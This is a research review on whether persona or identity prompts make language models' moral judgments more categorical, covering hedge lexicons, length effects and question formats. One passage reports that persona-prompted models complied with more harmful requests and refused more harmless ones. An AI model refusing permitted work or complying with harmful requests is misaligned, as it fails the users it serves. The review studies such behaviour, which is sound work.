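# Whether adopting a moral or group identity makes language models more categorical in ethical judgment

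## What a categorical moral judgment is and what an identity prompt does

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. Developers train it further to work as an assistant, and users often tell the assistant to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a judge, a conservative, a utilitarian or a believer. This instruction is an identity prompt, and the character it describes is a persona. Researchers use personas to stand in for survey respondents, and companies build them into products. Some of the questions personas answer are moral, and a persona can change which side the model takes. No study so far seems to have directly tested the whole question of whether a persona also makes the model take that side with fewer conditions and less doubt.

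Suppose a nurse learns that a colleague gave a patient the wrong dose. The patient was unharmed, and the colleague, who is close to losing her job, begs the nurse to keep quiet. Should the nurse report the error? A graded judgment might be: "Probably yes. Loyalty counts for something, and nobody came to harm, but the ward can't fix a problem it doesn't know about. If the hospital sacks people for honest slips, I'd be less sure." A categorical judgment might be: "Yes. She must report it. Hiding a medication error is plainly wrong." Both reach the same verdict, but the categorical judgment leaves out the competing reasons, the condition and the doubt that qualify the graded one. A researcher who recorded only the verdicts would miss this difference.

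### Five signs that come apart

Studies of moral answers pick up different traces of a categorical judgment, and it is easy to treat one as proof of another. Five of them need separate names:

- Committing to one option: the answer picks a side where it could have declined to.
- Rating extremity: the distance of a rating from the midpoint of its scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a 7 lies three points out and a 5 only one.
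- Wording: the mix of hedges, which weaken commitment ("perhaps", "it seems"), and boosters, which strengthen it ("clearly", "certainly").
- Stated confidence: the certainty a model reports for its own answer, usually as a number.
- Refusing exceptions: the answer holds that a rule applies whatever the circumstances. This makes a judgment absolutist, which is a narrower thing than categorical.

A confident utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that does the most good overall, will say with certainty and without caveats that one should lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. Her answer is categorical, but she is not an absolutist about lying, because she will condemn the next lie if it does more harm than good. She may still be an absolutist about the utilitarian principle itself, so whether she counts as one depends on the rule in question. Conversely, someone can be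 only 60 percent sure of an absolutist rule, such as that killing an innocent person is always wrong. A model that replies "it depends" to every dilemma is consistent but never gives a categorical answer, so consistency across repeated questions doesn't show that a model's judgments are categorical.

Real answers also mix the signs. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) quotes a reply from a model trained in deontology, the view that some duties bind even when breaking them would do more good. Given the statement that one should maximize happiness, the model called the goal "laudable" and urged caution, then spoke of "inviolable moral constraints". Counting cautious words would make the reply look somewhat careful, but its content leaves no room for exceptions. This single reply shows that such mixing happens, but not how often.

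In people, two signs of categorical judgment, extreme ratings and refusing exceptions, are related but not identical. In *The Importance of Moral Construal*, Van Bavel, Packer and colleagues (2012) had students rate 120 actions on a seven-point scale, half for how morally good or bad they were and half for how good or bad they would be for the student personally. After each rating, the students said whether everyone should have to do the action, or nobody should be allowed to, "without exception". Moral ratings were slightly more extreme than personal ones (5.53 against 5.32 on a squared-distance score, a difference at the very edge of statistical significance). They also predicted the no-exceptions rating a little better, with a coefficient of 0.75 against 0.70. The link is strong but not perfect, so people may judge some acts very bad and still not want to ban them outright.

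Wording deserves particular suspicion in language models. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023, *Navigating the Grey Area*) added phrases of certainty or doubt to trivia questions and counted correct answers. On one set of questions, an early GPT-3 model scored 42 percent after "I'm certain it's" and 56 percent after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". The model is old and the questions weren't about ethics, but the result suggests that confident phrasing comes at least partly from patterns in how people write, and that it can fail to match a model's accuracy.

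### How an identity prompt works

In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from sources such as books, news and web forums. Predicting what comes next in a speech or a quarrel requires some grasp of who is talking. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare the resulting model to an author who can write many characters. Post-training then works on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". Developers reinforce helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies and discourage harmful ones, which on this account refines one of those characters. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the account is.

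An identity prompt leaves all this training in place. The model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of the text it is given, and the prompt is part of that text. Saying that a model conditions on an identity means only that a prompt such as "You are a devout Catholic" makes some continuations more likely and others less likely.

The usual point of comparison, a no-persona baseline, is therefore not neutral. The same model answers the same question without an identity prompt, but it still answers as the Assistant, with the Assistant's manners and leanings. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) found in *Persona Perspectives* that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones when it had no system prompt. If a persona looks blunter than the baseline, part of the reason may be that post-training made the baseline unusually mild.

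There is a standard way to measure how much an identity matters, and it does not measure hardness. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, offer a model two answers, A and B, and compute the log odds

z = log p(A) − log p(B)

under two prompts that differ in a single attribute, say high against low tolerance for risk. The persona effect is the difference between the two values of z. Now suppose a model leans 80 to 20 towards reporting the nurse's colleague under one persona and 80 to 20 against it under another. The log odds are about 1.39 and −1.39, which makes a persona effect of 2.77. That is a large effect, and the model is exactly as decisive in both cases. To detect hardening one would have to ask whether z moved further from zero, and even then the number would say nothing about caveats or exceptions.

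Experimenters also write identity prompts in different ways. Many put the identity in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator sets before the conversation and that take priority over the user's messages. Kozlowski and colleagues used the single line "Respond as an American conservative Republican." In the personality test of *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), the system prompt sets up "a helpful assistant acting out a specific persona" and the user's message gives the persona. For moral dilemmas, the same paper casts the model as an impartial observer, which may conflict with the persona. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) tells the model that it is "roleplaying" and asks for an answer that begins with a whole number, a format in which hedging is unlikely to show.

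In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 earlier papers and found three common ways to assign a model an identity: direct address ("You are a Hispanic woman"), a third-person description ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and a mock interview in which the persona has already stated its gender or race. Some papers also signal a group through a name such as "Ms. Garcia". When Lutz and colleagues compared these methods on five open models, interviews and names produced less stereotyped text than explicit labels. Two experiments on the same persona may therefore produce different amounts of stereotyping because they word the prompt differently.

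### Whose identity it is

An identity in a moral question can belong to the model, the user, or someone in the dilemma. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) contrast "You are a concerned mother" with "The user is a concerned mother" in *Position is Power*. The first prompt tells the model to speak as the mother, while the second gives it a reason to tailor its answer to her. Making the nurse's colleague in the dilemma a Muslim or a union member changes the case itself, so any shift in the verdict is evidence about how the model treats those groups.

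The distinction matters because the user's identity also affects a model's judgments. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, ran 12,000 conversations with two small commercial models, neither of which was told to adopt an identity. The user conveyed one of twenty professions through four neutral messages about work, took no moral position, and then asked how wrong a given act was on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's ratings for killing averaged 99.5 and hardly varied with the user's profession. For breaking the law, the gap between the professions that drew the most lenient and the harshest ratings was 21.7 points in that model and 36.2 in GPT-4.1 mini. The design has no role-free condition, because in pilot runs the models attributed some profession to the user even after a generic opening.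 The experiment therefore shows that ratings vary with the user's role, but not whether they are harsher or more extreme when the user has a role than when the user has none.

Neumann and colleagues tested six commercial models with 50 demographic groups and found that stating the user's group biased the models' descriptions of people more in the system prompt than in a user message. An experiment that moves an identity from "I am" in the user's message to "You are" in the system prompt therefore changes both where the identity is stated and whether it belongs to the user or the model.

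### Why an identity might harden a judgment, and why it might not

The hypothesis comes from research on people. In *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) define a moral conviction as the belief that an attitude reflects one's core sense of right and wrong, which is distinct from certainty or importance. In pooled data on 21 issues, people with stronger convictions were more likely to see their view as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50) and as valid for all times and places (0.44). Luttrell and Togans (2021), summarizing earlier work, note that such people are also less willing to compromise. There is less evidence that group membership has the same effect. In *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, Novak and Skitka (2025) asked 984 people across three studies in the United States and India what their attitudes expressed. Expressing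 who one is as an individual predicted moral conviction, but expressing that one belongs to a group did not once the analysis included individual expression. *Moral and religious convictions* similarly finds that religious convictions depend on the authority of leaders and texts, while people hold moral ones regardless of what authorities or peers say. However, *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* reports that people judge moral issues with more confidence when they perceive a consensus, which a group can provide. If any of this carries over to models, a moral outlook should make answers more categorical than a group label does. A model that has just read "you are a Baptist" is not accountable to a congregation, so these effects could carry over only through the text that such people have written.

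The most direct way an identity prompt could make a model more categorical is through imitation. People who write as partisans or believers often write to persuade, and a model that predicts their text should pick up their tone along with their opinions. Kozlowski and colleagues looked for signs of this inside the models. They placed thousands of common words on two internal dimensions, one running from conservative to liberal and the other from bad to good. In Llama 3.1 8B without a system prompt, the two dimensions were unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). With a one-sentence liberal prompt, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (0.75), while with a conservative prompt, words closer to "conservative" were (0.79). Across eight models, the differences between the two personas resembled the differences between simple word models trained on liberal and on conservative news, podcasts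 and campaign emails (an average correlation of 0.64). A single sentence can therefore give a model something like a partisan's associations. This is evidence that the model takes sides, but not that it answers more categorically, because a speaker can think well of her own side and still hedge.

Stereotyping could add to the effect. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) points out that a demographic label may lead a model to draw on text about a group as well as text by its members, and that post-training may reward a model for assuming the typical member. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared models' predictions of what Republicans and Democrats believe with the answers of real survey respondents. Most of the models exaggerated the difference between the parties, and did so more than human guessers, although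 the exaggeration was uneven on moral questions. A caricature of a group member is likely to be blunt, but this is an inference that the study did not measure.

An identity prompt can also make a model lose the Assistant's own habits. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped 275 roles and 240 character traits inside three open models and located the default Assistant among them. Its nearest traits included "calm" and "moderate" in one model and "diplomatic" in another, and in both, "zealot" was among the roles furthest away. If moderation is part of the default character, then adopting almost any strong character makes the model less moderate.

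The same map gives a reason to expect the opposite. Some roles, such as lawyer and researcher, lie close to the Assistant, and models given such a role typically still described themselves as language models while offering, for example, legal advice. A model told to be a lawyer may therefore keep its caveats and may add a lawyer's caution. Professionals have good reasons to qualify what they say, and the model was trained on a lot of their writing.

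Group labels may also trigger caution that a model learned in post-training. Zhou, Liu and colleagues studied OLMo-3, another open model, and found that the first stage of post-training strengthened persona effects in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task. Contrasts between genders, however, shrank in all three tasks. This is what one would expect if the training had taught the model to play down gender, but the researchers did not test that explanation. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports a result that does not fit either expectation neatly. At the start of a conversation, models with a persona complied with harmful requests more often than the baseline did, but they also refused more harmless ones. Their responses to harmful requests moved back towards the baseline as the conversation went on, so an effect measured with a single question may fade over a long exchange.

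Each of these expectations can be true of a different persona. A zealot persona and a lawyer persona could shift a model's answers in opposite directions, and an experiment that averaged over both might show no effect of identity.

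## Counting hedges and certainty words in moral answers

Wording is the easiest sign of a categorical judgment to measure. A researcher lists hedges and boosters (certainty words) in a lexicon, and a program counts how often each appears in a model's answers. The method works on hundreds of thousands of answers, and anyone can check why an answer got its score. But the score depends heavily on which words are in the lexicon, and the lexicon leaves out many of the words that make a moral answer graded.

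### From words to a score

Two recent lexicons were made for moral and personal advice. The first comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, who scored the one-paragraph explanations that models gave for their verdicts on everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the words. The list has twelve hedges, among them "seem", "might", "perhaps" and "probably", and seven boosters: "clearly", "obviously", "definitely", "certainly", "undoubtedly", "unquestionably" and "absolutely".
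2. Match them. The program ignores capital letters and looks for whole words, so that "may" does not also match inside "maybe". "Seem" and "appear" match with any ending.
3. Handle negation. The program skips a marker if "not", "no", "never" or a similar word stands among the three words before it. "Not clearly wrong" therefore adds nothing to the boosters, but it doesn't count as a hedge either.
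4. Adjust for length. The program divides by the number of words and leaves out explanations of fewer than 20 words.

The result is a score called net stance:

net stance = (boosters − hedges) / words × 100

A positive score means that boosters outnumber hedges. The second lexicon comes from van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, a study of relationship advice. It has more hedges, including phrases such as "I think" and "hard to say", and eleven boosters. Van Nuenen describes no rule for negation and uses a different formula:

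certainty ratio = boosters / (hedges + boosters)

This score runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on the numbers of hedges and boosters in the answer. It is undefined for an answer that contains neither.

### Two answers, two rankings

Here are two invented answers to the question of whether the nurse should report her colleague's error. Each is 40 words long. The first is strict:

> Report it. A nurse must never hide a medication error, and a patient's chart must always be true. Perhaps the colleague will lose her job. That is sad, but it changes nothing about what the nurse has to do now.

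The second is conditional:

> She should clearly report it, although she also owes her colleague some loyalty. If the hospital sacks people for honest slips, her duty is weaker, and a quiet word with the ward manager might be enough to keep patients safe.

| Answer | Markers on the first list | Net stance | Markers on the second list | Certainty ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 boosters, 1 hedge | −2.5 | 2 boosters, 1 hedge | 0.67 |
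| Conditional | 1 booster, 1 hedge | 0 | 1 booster, 1 hedge | 0.50 |

The conditional answer is more assertive by net stance, but the strict answer is more assertive by the certainty ratio. The scores differ because van Nuenen's list counts "never" and "always" as boosters, whereas van Nuenen and Sachdeva's list omits "always" and uses "never" only to cancel other markers. A rule without exceptions, such as "one must never lie", therefore adds nothing to net stance, so a persona could make a model absolutist without changing that score.

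Including the two words can also cause miscounts. In "he always forgets your birthday", "always" describes a habit rather than how sure the adviser is. Without a negation rule, the "always" in "that isn't always wrong" also counts as a booster. Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, gives an extreme example from interviews with financial and political commentators, where a keyword count scored "never absolutely totally confident" as highly certain. With van Nuenen's list, that phrase would contain three boosters and get the maximum ratio of 1. The negation rule of van Nuenen and Sachdeva would remove "absolutely" and leave a score of zero, which is better but still doesn't capture the doubt.

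"Perhaps" in the strict answer counts as a hedge on both lists, even though it weakens only a prediction about the colleague's job and not the moral verdict.

### The caveats that neither list contains

The conditional answer includes a competing duty (loyalty) and a condition (how the hospital treats honest mistakes), and it treats the duty to report as a matter of degree ("weaker"). Removing all of this would not change the number of boosters or hedges counted with either list. Removing "unless", "except when" or "others would disagree" would not change the counts either, though people ordinarily qualify moral judgments in these ways.

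Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not count "however", "although" and "while" as hedges because these words organize a text rather than express doubt. They also excluded "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" after checking 200 uses and finding no true hedges. For example, "your reaction is reasonable" is a moral claim. These exclusions are sound for measuring how sure a speaker sounds, but they remove useful evidence of graded judgment, since "although" often introduces a competing reason.

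Other studies count different words. The hedge list in *Who Flips?* (2026), a study of how models respond to counterarguments, includes "however", "although", "but" and "on the other hand". It would pick up the loyalty clause and also the "but" in the strict answer, which introduces a refusal to budge. The program also matches letters inside longer words, so "thoughtful" would count as a hedge because it contains "though". *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) lists 65 expressions of certainty, including "must". Counting "must" is risky in ethics, where it usually states an obligation. "She must weigh loyalty against safety" would count as certain, although it describes a duty to deliberate.

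A model can also judge whether an answer is hedged. *Jagged Judges* (2026) instructs a model to label an answer as hedged if it contains opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats, and gives "with the exception of" as an example. A model following these instructions should label the conditional answer as hedged because of the loyalty clause alone. However, the label is harder to trace to particular words, and it covers both doubt and exceptions.

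Some caveats, however, have little content. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) separates hedges that limit a claim from what he calls performed hesitancy, meaning stock phrases such as "deeply nuanced", or "it depends" with no account of what it depends on. He compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by other people and 75 by language models. The models' essays had 0.114 such phrases per sentence, about twice the rate in either human group (0.057 and 0.058). The exact rates are uncertain because Bakhshi allows for annotation by a language model and did not formally test its reliability against human coders. If an identity prompt removed only these phrases, the answers would sound blunter but keep all their reasons and conditions.

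### How length distorts the count

Longer answers tend to contain more hedges and more certainty words, and an identity can change how long an answer is. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmless medical questions to five open models, either with no introduction or after a line such as "As a physician, I need to know". Answers averaged 188 words for anonymous users, 259 for self-described patients, and 268 for physicians and researchers. The paper reports an increase of about 45 to 47 percent, probably from its statistical model of log word counts, since the plain averages rise by 38 to 43 percent. Only the users had identities in this study, but giving a model a persona could plausibly lengthen or shorten its answers too.

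Suppose a model uses two hedges per 100 words regardless of who is asking. A 188-word answer would then contain about 3.8 hedges and a 268-word answer about 5.4. The raw count would be about 40% higher for the longer answer, even though the model hedges at the same rate in both.

Dividing by length fixes this only if the added text resembles the rest. If a model writes four hedges and no boosters in 188 words, its net stance is −2.1. Adding 80 words of practical instructions with no hedges or boosters raises the score to −1.5, which makes the model look firmer even though all four hedges remain. This shift of about 0.6 is large for this measure. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva reworded dilemmas, the biggest average change they found was 0.08, or about one marker in 1,200 words.

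This kind of padding does not affect the certainty ratio, but the ratio is unstable when an answer has few markers. An answer with one booster and no hedges scores 1, and adding a single "might" lowers it to 0.5. Comparing a persona with a no-persona baseline therefore requires the raw counts and answer lengths as well as the ratio.

A faulty adjustment for length can produce a spurious correlation. Chen counted negative and emphatic words in 85 interviews and found that, for the investor Ray Dalio, the monthly scores for the two had a correlation of 0.85. When a language model classified each sentence in context, the correlation dropped to 0.21. Chen attributes the difference to the word list ignoring context, and examples like the one above support him. But the printed formula divides a month's total count by the average interview length, when it should divide by the combined length of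 that month's interviews. If Chen applied it as printed, a month with five interviews would score roughly five times as high as a month with one, for both negative and emphatic words. That could account for much of the original correlation. It would also explain why negative words correlated just as strongly with hedges (0.87).

### Whether hedges reveal confidence

A persona's answers may contain fewer hedges because the model is more confident in its verdict, or only because its style has changed. To tell which, researchers need a measure of confidence that doesn't depend on wording. They usually ask the same question many times and check whether the answers agree.

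Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, applied this to 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each sentence in an answer, they sampled more answers to the same question and had another model check whether those answers contradicted the sentence. They used the share that did not contradict it as the model's confidence in the sentence, then averaged the confidence of all sentences containing a given hedge. If a model used "perhaps" consistently, its average confidence for "perhaps" would be similar on every set of questions and different from its average for "probably".

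The models mostly did not behave this way. A hedge's average confidence on one set of questions was off by 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1, for new sentences from the same set, and by 0.12 to 0.29 for sentences from other sets. The averages for different hedges were also close together. Their order looked fairly stable across sets partly because Liu and Cohan had included "no hedge" as one of the markers. Without it, the correlation between rankings on different sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for one model, Qwen3-32B, though it held steady for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

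So the presence of a hedge carries some information about confidence, but the choice of hedge adds little. This mildly supports the moral lexicons' practice of giving every hedge the same weight. It is also a reason not to compare scores between different kinds of question, such as medical dilemmas and family quarrels.

Liu and Cohan had told the models to mark their uncertainty. Without such an instruction, hedging is a weak sign that an answer is wrong. Sadi and colleagues also asked their five models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in a version with a key detail missing, and two human raters coded the wording of the answers. The models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones. Given one wrong and one right answer, someone judging by wording alone would identify the wrong one about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent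 by chance.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared hedges with other signals of confidence in 23 open models and seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that a model assigned to the options matched its accuracy best, followed by agreement across repeated answers, then hedges, and finally confidence stated as a number. Native speakers' judgments of how much confidence each hedge conveyed did not match the models' internal confidence.

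All of these questions had right answers, which many moral dilemmas lack. Researchers could still use repetition on dilemmas by asking a persona the same question ten times and checking whether its verdict changes. Until someone compares that consistency with hedging, a drop in hedging shows that the answers sound more certain, but not that the model has become more certain. The change in wording still matters because it affects what users read.

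### Models compared with human advisers

Van Nuenen used the certainty ratio to compare models with people. He gave four small, cheap models the text of 11,565 posts from the Reddit forum r/relationship_advice, with no instructions or persona, and compared their replies with the highest-voted substantial comment on each post. He also computed a "leave ratio", which is the number of words such as "leave", "divorce" and "run" as a share of those words plus words such as "stay", "communicate" and "forgive". He separately examined 153 posts on which at least 70 percent of the qualifying comments used the language of leaving.

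| Adviser | Certainty ratio | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 high-agreement posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comment | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Even the Reddit commenters used more hedges than boosters (their ratio is below 0.5), but every model hedged more than they did. The models used diagnostic terms such as "red flag" about as often as the commenters did, but were much less likely to tell the writer to act. For a woman whose partner tracked her location and restricted her friendships, the top comment was "This is textbook abuse. Leave." A model suggested an open conversation about how his behavior made her feel.

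Van Nuenen concludes that the models have a ceiling on directive advice, however clear the case is. He considers safety training the most likely cause, though his design can't separate it from the effects of training data. His figures support a weaker claim, that the models respond to the case but less than the commenters do. On the high-agreement posts, each model's leave ratio rose by 0.14 to 0.20, while the commenters' rose by 0.29. Part of the commenters' rise is due to how van Nuenen selected these posts, which he chose because the commenters talked of leaving. A fairer test uses the 891 posts that all four models had classified as involving harm. On those posts, the models' leave ratio was 0.39 and the commenters' was 0.64. On posts where none of the models had found harm, the models' ratio was 0.28.

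The human replies are also unusual because votes on this forum reward blunt and confident advice, as van Nuenen stresses. The gap therefore doesn't show that models are less certain than a typical friend or counselor. The lexicon seems good enough for comparing large groups of answers. When two people read 50 pairs of human and model replies, they both saw a clear difference in certainty in 25 pairs and agreed on its direction in 24 of those. But this is little evidence that the score for any single answer is right.

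Without a persona, these models were mild enough to leave an identity prompt plenty of room to make their answers firmer.

### The nearest tests with a persona

No study so far seems to have counted hedges and certainty words in moral answers given under a moral or political identity and compared the counts with a no-persona baseline, though two come close.

The first is a side experiment by van Nuenen on 500 posts. He told the same models to respond as a commenter on r/relationship_advice would. The gap between models and humans shrank by 48 percent for hedging and by 38 percent for recommendations to leave. The gap in what he calls permission grew by 77 percent, as the models leaned even more towards validating feelings ("that sounds really hard") over authorizing a step ("you can leave"). The effect also varied by model, with DeepSeek writing "DUMP HER" while GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging.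 This is evidence that a persona can reduce hedging in advice with a moral side. But the prompt named a forum known for its blunt style, so the models may have just imitated that style, and belonging to a forum is a weak form of group identity. The mixed result also shows that answers can contain fewer hedges without more often telling someone what to do.

The second is Won and Hu's *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026). They gave eight models 600 questions about getting along with colleagues, friends, partners and relatives, and told them to answer in English as a native speaker of, say, Korean. For comparison, the models answered the same questions in Korean and the researchers had the replies translated. Their twelve lexicon measures included counts of certainty and tentativeness words. With the persona, the models' advice was generally more direct, and they favored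 confronting the other person more often when they had to choose a course of action. However, the study mainly compares two ways of getting a "Korean" answer, rather than a persona with no persona, and the questions are more often about tact than about right and wrong. Direct advice can also be hedged, as in "Tell him tonight, though I may be wrong about this."

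## How question format changes decisiveness without any persona

A model's moral answers can become firmer without any identity prompt. Asking for the verdict before the explanation, moving the instructions, or removing an option such as "it depends" can each change how often the model commits to one side. If experimenters change one of these while adding a persona, they can't tell which change made the answers firmer.

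### One set of dilemmas, four formats

The most detailed evidence comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva, whose word counts the previous section described. They collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged each post by choosing one of five verdicts: the writer is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, nobody is, or there isn't enough information. The models also judged eleven rewritten versions of each post, for a total of 129,156 judgments. Trivial edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, flipped 7.5 percent of verdicts, about as often as a model gave inconsistent verdicts on the same unchanged post. Retelling the story in neutral language, in the first or third person, flipped 24.3 percent.

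A separate test of 14,400 evaluations varied the format instead of the story. It compared four ways of asking:

- Verdict-first: the user's message contains the instructions and the post, and asks for a verdict and then a one-paragraph explanation.
- Explanation-first: the same, but the explanation comes before the verdict.
- System prompt: the instructions move to the system prompt, and the user's message contains only the post.
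- No instructions: the model sees only the post, and another model sorts its free answer into one of the five verdicts.

On the 100 posts in this test that kept their original wording, the models blamed one party alone in 78.8 percent of verdicts when the instructions were in the system prompt, 71.0 percent in the verdict-first format, and 67.2 percent in the explanation-first format. The gap between the system prompt and verdict-first formats was 31 verdicts out of 400. Many more verdicts changed, but some of the changes cancelled out. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that differed from those in the verdict-first format, next to how often three identical runs failed to agree.

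| Model | Three identical runs | Explanation-first | System prompt | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 21 | 39 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 13 | 11 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 27 | 19 | 51 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.8 | 30 | 21 | 69 |

GPT-4.1 may account for most of the rise in one-sided blame. It changed the most verdicts when the instructions moved, although it was the most consistent model when nothing changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had chosen the posts so that GPT-4.1's original verdicts fell equally into four groups, two of which (everyone at fault and nobody at fault) don't blame one party alone. Its rate of one-sided blame therefore started at 50 percent, probably well below its usual rate, so almost any disturbance would have tended to raise it. This bias can't easily explain the lower figure for explanation-first, because it should have raised that figure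 too. The instructions in the system prompt were also shorter and described the verdicts in slightly different words, so the test changed more than their placement.

With no instructions, 21 percent of answers gave no verdict, compared with 2 percent for the system prompt and 0.2 percent for explanation-first. The models blamed the writer in 9.2 percent of answers, compared with 38.2 percent in the verdict-first format, and tended to offer sympathy and practical advice. The 21 percent figure is probably too high, because the sorting model overcounted answers without a verdict on a check sample that included many ambiguous answers. It classified 40 percent of that sample as having no verdict, while human raters classified 15 to 19 percent that way. If it overcounted by the same factor everywhere, the true figure would be 8 to 10 percent.

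The instructions for these posts began "You are a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas", which is a weak identity prompt. The model was therefore told to judge even without a persona. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the structure of the task leads models to act as a "moral judge", which they don't do by default.

Letting a model reason at length before answering barely made its verdicts more consistent across question formats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three structured formats for 69.2 percent of posts with extended reasoning and 67.8 percent without it. For DeepSeek's reasoning and standard models, the figures were 61.3 and 58.6 percent.

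### When placement passes for identity

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that one-sided blame rose from 71 to 79 percent when they moved all the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, without adding a persona. If researchers made the same move while adding "You are a conservative", they might attribute a similar rise to the conservative identity, even though the move alone could explain it.

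A similar problem affects the study by Neumann and colleagues, who told models which group the user belonged to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but that they "typically occupy the middle ground" when the user's own message did. However, only the system prompt included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", so the blunter description could come from where the identity appeared, from the extra instruction, or from both.

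### Slightly surer words, less one-sided verdicts

Retelling the Reddit posts also changed how the models worded their explanations. Net stance (boosters minus hedges per 100 words) rose by 0.048 for posts in the neutral first person and 0.082 for those in the third person. The explanations averaged about 90 words, so even the larger increase amounts to one more booster or one fewer hedge in about every thirteen explanations, though Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call both shifts substantial.

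It is also uncertain why the wording became very slightly firmer. Only the instructions for the retold posts included the phrase "a clear judgment", and this request alone could have had that effect. Yet the models took sides less often, as their verdicts shifted from blaming one party towards blaming everyone or nobody.

### Giving the model a way not to choose

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each question gave the patients' ages, drinking habits and numbers of dependent children. The 14 pairs of patients came from an earlier study of people. Nine pairs differed in only one respect, while the other five involved trade-offs, such as a 32-year-old with two children against an 18-year-old with none. Each model answered all 14 questions 60 times.

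When they had to pick a patient, people chose the less popular one in 17.3 percent of answers, while eight models did so in 0.2 to 6.2 percent. The gap may show only that people differ from each other, because the experiment compared many people with each model asked many times. Dickerson and colleagues tested hesitation more directly in a second experiment by adding the option "Flip a coin". People used it across most of the pairs, while models used it in very few. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models did, but still much less often than people did.

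The researchers then replaced the coin with four other options, each based on a different idea of what indecision is:

- "Both patients deserve the kidney"
- "Neither patient deserves the kidney"
- "Both patients are too similar"
- "I need more information"

The models still rarely chose not to decide, although for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash the rate depended on the wording. Someone who asks for a coin toss may be certain that the two patients have equal claims and that chance is the fair way to decide, which is a categorical view. A request for more information expresses uncertainty about the facts, but perhaps not about the ethics. None of the options allows the answer "Patient A, but only just", although many graded judgments would take that form.

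Procedure also affected how often the models flipped the coin. They could normally see their earlier answers, but when each question was asked separately, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped the coin for two pairs of patients who differed only in drinking. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 almost always flipped it at a very high temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are), but much of what they wrote was gibberish. Training on 3,960 human decisions made four open models flip the coin more often, but more than 60 percent of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient.

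Models were far more indecisive when given a different way to avoid choosing. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When the models compared two values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy, they gave one of these answers between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time. In concrete dilemmas, Llama models mostly picked a side, while some small Mistral models almost never did. The kidney study used other models and another subject, so the wording of the options may not explain the whole contrast. It could still explain part of it, because "it depends" is a more natural thing for an assistant to say about a hard question than "flip a coin" is about a dying patient.

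Giving a model the option not to answer may affect whether it takes a side more than which side it takes. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added a "Skip" option to yes-or-no tests of social bias, and the balance among the remaining answers rarely shifted by more than 5 percentage points. The tests covered stereotypes, not moral dilemmas, but if the result carries over, a forced choice can still show which way a persona pushes a model, though it is a poor measure of how firmly the model holds the view.

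### What a near-unanimous answer hides

A persona can't make recent models much more decisive in forced choices, because they usually pick the same side nearly every time already. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) estimated how likely models were to choose the rule-breaking action in a range of scenarios. For older models such as Llama 2 7B, the probability often fell between 25 and 75 percent. For newer and larger ones such as GPT-5.1, it was usually close to 0 or 100.

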